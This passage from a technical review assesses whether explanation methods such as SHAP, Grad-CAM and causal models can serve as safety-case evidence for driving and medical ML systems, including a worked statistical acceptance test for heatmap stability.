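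None of the example's requirements mentions attributions. However, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires evidence that gives confidence in the absence of unintended properties, which attributions could help provide. Removing German signs from the data still leaves German junctions where traffic keeps to the right. If the detector uses the side of the road as a cue, it may miss more signs in the UK. An attribution could reveal this reliance early, but a test on British roads would be stronger evidence because it counts the misses directly.

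### Nineteen criteria for explanation methods

Priyadershi and colleagues, all of NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for automated driving, examined what explanation methods can contribute throughout the safety lifecycle. They searched AMLAS and the three ISO documents for passages that explicitly or implicitly call for explanatory evidence, and from these derived 19 criteria across seven stages. For example, they turned the chain of errors in ISO/PAS 8800 into the criterion that a method's output must contain a directed path from an input condition to dangerous behaviour.

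Six classes of methods were scored on every criterion. A method gets 2 points if its type of output satisfies the criterion, 1 if it partly satisfies it, and 0 if it cannot satisfy it however well the method works. On the directed-path criterion, a structural causal model gets 2 because it is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, gets 1 because it shows only one path at a time. SHAP gets 0 because its output is a ranked list without arrows.

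The table gives the number of criteria each method satisfies, partly satisfies and fails. The last column gives each method's total points out of 38.

| Method | Satisfied | Partly | Failed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
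| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

A chain-of-causation trace is a short text in which the driving model states its action, the object concerned and the reason.

For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues compare the better of the two causal methods (structural causal models and causal tracing) with the best of the other four:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best causal score} - \text{best non-causal score}}{2 \times \text{number of criteria}}$$

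The rubric has four criteria for hazard identification: a directed path, the size of the effect, control of confounding (other factors that could explain the effect) and a list of triggering conditions. The structural causal model gets all 8 points, and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, gets 3. The gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. Under the rubric, a stage needs a causal method if the gap is at least 30%, so hazard identification needs one.

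| Stage | Criteria | Gap | Admissible attribution methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% | neither |
| Safety requirements | 2 | 0% | SHAP |
| Data management | 3 | 50% | neither |
| Model development | 1 | below 0% | neither |
| Model verification | 2 | 0% | SHAP and Grad-CAM |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | 0% | neither |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% | neither |

The chain-of-causation trace scores highest at the model development stage. Researchers often use SHAP and Grad-CAM at that stage, according to Priyadershi and colleagues' reading of two surveys, one of which is *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), which covers 84 papers. Neither survey included any use of structural causal models.

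### Association and intervention

The low scores for SHAP and Grad-CAM rest on a distinction by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Recordings might show that cars miss more stop signs when their wipers are on. This is an association, and it does not mean that switching on the wipers on a dry day would cause misses, since rain may explain both. Pearl writes the average outcome $Y$ after someone sets $X$ to a value $x$ as

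$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=x)]$$

which can differ from the average outcome in the cases where $X$ merely happened to equal $x$. A third level concerns counterfactuals, such as whether the car would have stopped in this particular case if it had not rained. Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, Grad-CAM and chain-of-causation traces on the level of association. They conclude that no improvement to these methods can answer a question about interventions.

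That is too strict for some versions of SHAP. When the tester calculates Shapley values by setting missing features to zero and rerunning the model, each run is an intervention on the model's input, so the values describe how the network reacts to altered inputs. But they do not trace a path from rain on the road to a missed sign to a collision, so SHAP would still fail the criterion about directed paths.

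### The test on 1,996 driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on one of NVIDIA's driving systems, a network that takes camera images and produces text and a planned path. They applied seven perturbations, at several strengths each, to 1,996 real driving clips: brightness, darkness, Gaussian noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a partly blocked sensor. This produced 40 versions of every clip, or 79,840 cases.

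The experiment used SHAP to explain a simpler model that predicts how far the planned path deviates, not the driving network itself. On new data, the simpler model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the deviation, so a poor ranking may come from that model and not from SHAP. The experiment also provides no evidence about heatmaps, and Grad-CAM could not run on this network.

The researchers paid particular attention to silent failures, in which the end of the path moved by more than 1 metre but the text stayed the same. In 52.9% of the matched cases, SHAP ranked the active perturbation among its top five features. How good this is depends on the number of features, since a random ranking would reach 50% with ten features and 25% with twenty.

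The structural causal model identified only three of the seven perturbations as causes of path deviation: brightness, darkness and Gaussian noise. It also identified fog when the researchers loosened the statistical test, but never motion blur, rain or the blocked sensor. Yet a plain comparison of clean and altered clips found that all seven had an effect. The researchers attribute the omissions to a test too weak to detect small effects in sparse data.

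These results show that admissible output can be wrong. The graph gets full marks for a directed path because it has arrows, even though the arrow from rain is missing. An engineer who trusted it would conclude that rain does not affect the planned path. The data were also insufficient to infer causes from symptoms. A diagnosis learned from the downstream signals was right in 30.4% of cases, compared with 30.8% for always naming the most common answer.

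All three methods missed the cause in one example. The car was approaching a stop signal slowly when a change in brightness moved its planned path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model's learned signal pointed to a downstream symptom. The text did not change, but only examples with unchanged text were eligible for selection. The quarter of altered cases with the largest deviations is a fairer test of the text, which changed in 48.4% of them.

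Attributions that fail the rubric can still help with screening. If SHAP ranks brightness highly in many failures, engineers can test the system at different brightness levels. Priyadershi and colleagues accept this use, provided nobody treats the ranking as the main evidence of a cause. The University of York's *interpretability requirements* similarly lists accident investigation as a use of explanations for single decisions.

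The comparison of clean and altered clips is an intervention by Pearl's definition, because Priyadershi and colleagues added the fog themselves and left the rest of the clip unchanged. It directly measures the effect of artificial fog on the planned path. The paper describes it as a correlational screen, which understates its value. For conditions that a tester can create, such an experiment is simpler than a causal graph, and in this case it found more. A causal model is more useful for accident records, where nobody can repeat the same drive without the rain.

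### How reliable are the rubric's verdicts?

Priyadershi and colleagues did the scoring themselves. Their three verdicts in favour of causal methods hold if any single score changes by one point. If two scores each move one point against the causal methods, the gap falls to 25% for incident investigation and 17% for data management, both below the 30% threshold, while hazard identification still passes at 37.5%. The researchers plan to have outside experts review the criteria and repeat the scoring without seeing the original scores, and they promise to downgrade any verdict that remains in dispute.

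The verdicts depend even more on what "cause" means. Priyadershi and colleagues use Pearl's definition and acknowledge that others would favour causal methods less. They list five of the 19 criteria as their own formalisations of what the clauses imply. All five are among the 11 criteria for the three stages where causal methods do best.

Safety engineers often use "causal" more loosely. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) is about how failures arise, such as from unsuitable training data or unforeseen changes in the environment. AMLAS links a machine-learning failure to a hazard by a simple chain of events. An engineer can draw such a chain from knowledge of the vehicle. For example, glare hides the sign, the detector misses it, the planner does not brake and the car enters the junction. Tests can then check each link. The safety case would contain a causal chain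 that no explanation method produced, so the standards' demand for one does not by itself create a need for causal explanation software.

The largest gap, in hazard identification, is also questionable because three of its four criteria cite ISO/PAS 8800, mostly its clauses on analysing the AI system after the hazards are known. ISO/PAS 8800 states that hazard analysis is outside its scope and belongs to the work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The demand for a causal path may be justified, but it fits the later analysis of the AI system better than the search for hazards.

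A smaller concern is that the researchers work for NVIDIA, which supplied both the data and the driving system, so the results need repeating elsewhere. But the rubric does not obviously favour the company, since the texts its own system produces score only 15 of 38 points. Priyadershi and colleagues themselves call the agreement between the rubric and the experiment a sanity check, not a validation. It is not independent support, because SHAP always returns scores and a causal model always returns a graph, so the predicted types of output were certain to appear.

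The rubric also leaves out stability and fidelity, because it scores only the type of output. Grad-CAM is admissible for model verification even if camera noise moves its heatmap from the stop sign to a billboard.

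## What can explanation evidence support in a safety case?

Explanation evidence can support narrow claims, such as that a detector's heatmaps change little under a camera's noise. Together with fidelity tests, it can also support claims about which parts of an image the detector uses. It cannot show on its own that a product is safe, and certification specialists mostly expect other evidence to support that claim.

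### What certification specialists expect

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a working group from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railways and other organisations wrote that explanations could serve two purposes in certification, giving the authority confidence in a system and helping an operator control it (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021). For the first purpose, the group found no concrete method for producing evidence that an explanation is correct.

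The explanation an operator needs depends on the operator's task. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis needs the model's reasons, but a driver who has to take over within seconds needs to know what is happening and what to do. Details of the network's logic could slow the driver down. Delseny and colleagues left open how much explainability certification needs, if any.

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in early 2024. They used purposive sampling, choosing people for their knowledge of explainable AI or certification rather than at random. This suits a study that collects arguments, but readers can infer little about how common a view is elsewhere from the number of interviewees who held it.

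The interviewees used explanations to find biases and to communicate with other experts. They had less success when the relationships in the data were unknown or too complex. They also lacked clear guidance on when and how to use the methods, and found it difficult or impossible to judge the quality of an explanation objectively. This last problem is the most serious for certification, because an assessor can hardly rely on evidence that nobody can check. The interviewees had more hope of certifying models through formal verification, which proves properties of a model mathematically or statistically, and through transparent model design.

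*AI Certification* (Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, 2025) combined these interviews with an earlier study of German companies in the car, finance and food industries. It concluded that certification will rely mainly on analysing the processes developers use to create AI systems, with explanations as an additional asset. Both studies report what practitioners expect, and neither measured whether assessors find more faults with explanations than without them. The interviews also came before many of the stability experiments from 2025 and 2026, although those results would probably not have made the interviewees more optimistic.

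A product needs testing even if it was developed through a good process. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a complete self-certification of software that recognises emotions in faces, in which technical testing revealed reliability problems that documentation alone could miss. Similarly, only a test can show whether heatmaps are stable, even if development records show that the manufacturer looked at them.

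### An argument pattern for interpretability

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument that could include such tests. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developers first state why the project needs interpretability. They must then show that they use the right method, in the right context (time, setting and audience) and in the right format. The claim about the method requires that the explanation is of the right type and is faithful enough to the model.

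The table applies the pattern to the stop-sign detector. The row on stability is an addition to the pattern.

| Claim | For the stop-sign detector | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right type | the heatmap shows which part of an image one detection depended on | description of the method and its settings |
| Faithful | the network used the highlighted area | weight randomisation, and edits that remove only the lettering |
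| Stable (added) | the highlighted area stays in place under camera noise | noise test on a random sample |
| Right context | engineers and the assessor see the heatmaps before approval | development and assessment records |
| Right format | the heatmap is fine enough to separate the lettering from the pole | trial in which people read heatmaps with known answers |

Ward and Habli warn that explanations can vary significantly when the input changes slightly, which can mislead users. They do not turn this warning into a separate claim, so a developer could complete the argument without a noise test. A separate claim would also require the developer to state the noise level in the claim's context.

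Their own example, the retinal system that AMLAS also uses, avoids the hardest part, which is showing that the explanation is faithful, because its labelled regions are faithful by design. Developers who use heatmaps need separate evidence of fidelity. Clinicians can check the retinal system's regions, but not how the second network turns them into a diagnosis.

### A worked acceptance test

Suppose the manufacturer of the stop-sign detector claims that, for at least 95% of in-scope images with unchanged predictions, the top 10% of heatmap pixels with and without the stated sensor noise have an IoU of at least 0.6. Since both sets are the same size, an IoU of 0.6 means that 75% of the top pixels stay in the top 10%. In a 224 × 224 heatmap, that is about 3,760 of 5,020 pixels. Two random selections of the same size would have an IoU of about 0.05.

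The tester draws in-scope images at random, makes one noisy copy of each, and sets aside the images whose predicted class changes. This continues until 59 images remain, and all 59 have to reach the required overlap. If the true pass rate were 95% or lower, the probability of 59 passes in a row would be at most

$$0.95^{59} = 0.0485$$

This probability is below 5%, so 59 images without a failure support the claim at 95% confidence. With 58 images, the probability would be 5.1%, which is just too high.

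The calculation requires 59 independent images. Video frames of the same sign resemble each other, so 59 frames of six signs could provide as little information as six trials. Six passes support a pass rate of only 61% at the same confidence.

Adding artificial noise to a recorded image makes the test slightly too easy, because two real frames of the same scene differ by more than a frame and its noisy copy. Each real frame contains its own camera noise. If that noise is independent between frames and has a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two frames has a standard deviation of 2.8, while adding the same amount of noise to a recorded frame produces a difference of only 2. Recording each scene twice with a fixed camera avoids the problem.

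A test that allows no failures often rejects good heatmaps. If 99% of a detector's heatmaps are stable, it still has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 trials. A larger test can allow some failures and support the same claim at the same confidence:

| Failures allowed | Images needed | Chance of passing if 99% of heatmaps are stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
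| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If the tester plans for 59 images, sees one failure and then adds 34 more to use the second row, the detector gets two chances to pass. With a true pass rate of 95%, the probability of accepting the claim then rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

The claim also covers only images whose predicted class stays the same under noise. If noise changes the predicted class in 20% of in-scope images and 95% of the rest pass, only 76% of all in-scope images keep both their class and a similar heatmap.

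### What the test leaves unproved

Even a perfect result leaves these questions open:

| Unproved | Why the detector could pass anyway | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | an edge detector's outlines are stable but do not depend on the network | weight randomisation and tests that edit the image |
| Correct predictions | the network can misread a sign in the same way with and without noise | accuracy test on labelled images |
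| Rare conditions | heatmaps could fail in every foggy night scene if such scenes make up less than 5% of images | a separate sample for each condition |
| Benefit to users | people may ignore or misread a stable heatmap | study of people working with and without heatmaps |

Rare conditions may not appear in the sample. If foggy nights make up 2% of in-scope images, a random sample of 59 has a 30% chance of containing none. The test also does not cover the worst possible change to an image, unlike a mathematical stability guarantee. In the FDA researchers' framework, the test would count only as evidence of consistency.

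The result is still useful for an argument such as the earlier one, that the miss rate will hold at new junctions because the detector relies on the sign's lettering. With stable heatmaps, engineers will not get a different answer from each frame, so it is reasonable to examine that argument further. They then need fidelity tests to show that the lettering affects detection, and tests at new junctions to show that the miss rate holds.

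### Attributions as primary proof

*Explainable AI* (2026) proposes an ambitious role for explanations, calling explainability "a core scientific instrument for certifying and auditing AI systems". It recommends that regulators move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". It argues that performance tests are valid only within limited bounds and leave some biases and causes of failure unknown.

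This argument is appealing because understanding a system can help predict how it will behave outside the test set. An engineer who knows the mechanics of a bridge can calculate how it will behave under a load that nobody has tried. An assessor who understood a detector equally well could judge how it would perform in road scenes that nobody has recorded. That understanding could also expose a dormant fault like the one Shakhovska and colleagues constructed, which ordinary test images never trigger.

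A bridge engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge fails, but nobody can calculate from current attributions, such as heatmaps, whether a detector misses fewer than 0.2% of stop signs. Günther and colleagues proved that even an exact local explanation can leave a model's behaviour on other inputs undetermined. For driving systems, Priyadershi and colleagues reject SHAP and Grad-CAM as evidence for identifying hazards.

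Delseny and colleagues note that a sufficiently complete causal model of a neural network could replace the network. "Trust by understanding" is therefore a better argument for choosing a simpler model than for adding heatmaps to an opaque one.

But a simpler model can be less accurate. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) compared models that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The neural network had an AUC of 0.92, while logistic regression, which is easier to interpret, had an AUC of 0.83. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who is ready above a random patient who is not, so guessing gives 0.5.) Jia and colleagues chose the network and used explanations as one part of a larger safety argument.

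### Attributions as supporting evidence

In the ventilator example, Jia and colleagues averaged feature attributions over the whole dataset. The highest-scoring features included sedation level, oxygen supply and ventilator mode, which match clinical guidance. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The researchers used this result to support the claim that the network's predictions rest on clinically valid associations. Such attributions can add to accuracy figures because an accurate model might instead exploit a quirk of one hospital's records, which testing on more records from that hospital would not reveal.

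Agreement with clinical guidance is evidence that the attributions are plausible. The safety argument claims that the attribution method is a reasonable choice, and gives general reasons for choosing it. Evidence of the method's fidelity and stability would make that claim much stronger. The averages could also hide an effect of gender. If being male raised the score and being female lowered it by the same amount, the average signed attribution could be zero in a balanced dataset, even though gender affected every patient's score.

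Readers can also easily overinterpret supporting evidence. Jia and colleagues searched for changes that would reverse the prediction for one patient. Every reversal they found changed at least five of the 25 features, which they see as a sign of robustness for that patient. The result proves that changing five features can reverse the prediction, but it does not rule out that changing one or two could also do so. They acknowledge that results for one patient cannot establish the robustness of the whole model and that explanations alone cannot assure safety.

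How much an attribution adds to a safety case depends on how often a faulty model would produce the same attribution. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a detector does or does not rely on lettering. Suppose also that a heatmap would highlight the lettering in 90% of detectors that rely on it and in 80% of those that do not, because letters have sharp edges. Such a heatmap would raise the assessor's probability that the detector relies on lettering only from 50% to 53%. If fidelity tests cut that 80% to 20%, the same heatmap would raise it to 82%.

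The same reasoning applies to an example in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which assesses a network that finds faults in X-rays of welds. Two types of heatmap highlighted the dark line where metal was missing, and the paper presents this as evidence that the network's decision process is valid. An edge detector would probably highlight that line too, so this is weak evidence until someone tests whether the heatmaps depend on the network.

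Adding a second attribution method may not help much either. If the assessor treated it as independent and equally informative, a matching heatmap would raise the probability from 82% to 95%. But if both methods respond to sharp edges for the same reason, the second heatmap adds almost nothing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence in a safety case without considering dependence and common causes of failure. In the chest X-ray experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, one small change to an image caused seven methods to give misleading attributions together.

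The type of evidence also has to match the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven families of evidence, including empirical, mechanistic and expert-driven. Under this scheme, a noise test is empirical, and a radiologist's approval of a heatmap is expert-driven. A claim about what the network computes needs mechanistic evidence or an experiment on the network, which neither a stable heatmap nor a radiologist's approval provides.

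Under these conditions, attributions can reasonably serve as supporting evidence. The safety case should state which claim each attribution supports and what would follow if it were wrong. If the case could not show that the product is acceptably safe without using the attribution heatmaps, they are its primary evidence.

### Attributions as a development tool

Attributions need the least justification when they only suggest where to look for faults. Suppose a heatmap highlights the pole under a stop sign. The engineers can remove the pole from several hundred images and test whether the detector misses more signs. If it does, they can add training images of signs without poles and repeat the test. If it doesn't, they lose some time, but no false claim enters the safety case. The heatmap doesn't have to be stable, because one unusual heatmap can prompt a useful experiment.

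This role also fits the uses the interviewees found most promising. The weld example is more convincing here because a heatmap that highlights something other than the defect would give engineers a reason to investigate.

The follow-up test is essential. In the ventilator study, Jia and colleagues traced one wrong prediction back to the training patients who had influenced it most, which is an attribution to training examples instead of input features. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal, so the researchers left all such patients out of the training data. But three of 15 would be unremarkable if such patients made up a fifth of the training data. Leaving them out could also make the network worse at recognising patients who are likely to need the tube again. Comparing both versions of the network on many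 such patients would show whether the change had helped.

Developers may also get less help from these tools than researchers hope. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) surveyed software developers and found that they wanted explanations for tasks such as debugging, but that existing tools fell short. A tool that highlights some faults can also do harm if engineers stop looking for others.

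An unsuccessful search for faults is therefore weak evidence that none exist. If $p$ is the probability of a fault before the search and $d$ is the share of such faults that the search would find, the probability of a fault after finding nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With $p = 20\%$ and $d = 30\%$, the probability falls only to 15%. With $d = 90\%$, it falls to about 2%. A manufacturer that wants to use the fact that it found no faults as evidence needs to measure $d$. It can train several detectors with known faults, such as reliance on a sticker that appears on every stop-sign pole in the training images, and record how many its engineers identify from the heatmaps. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, so these should resemble the dangerous faults listed in the hazard analysis.
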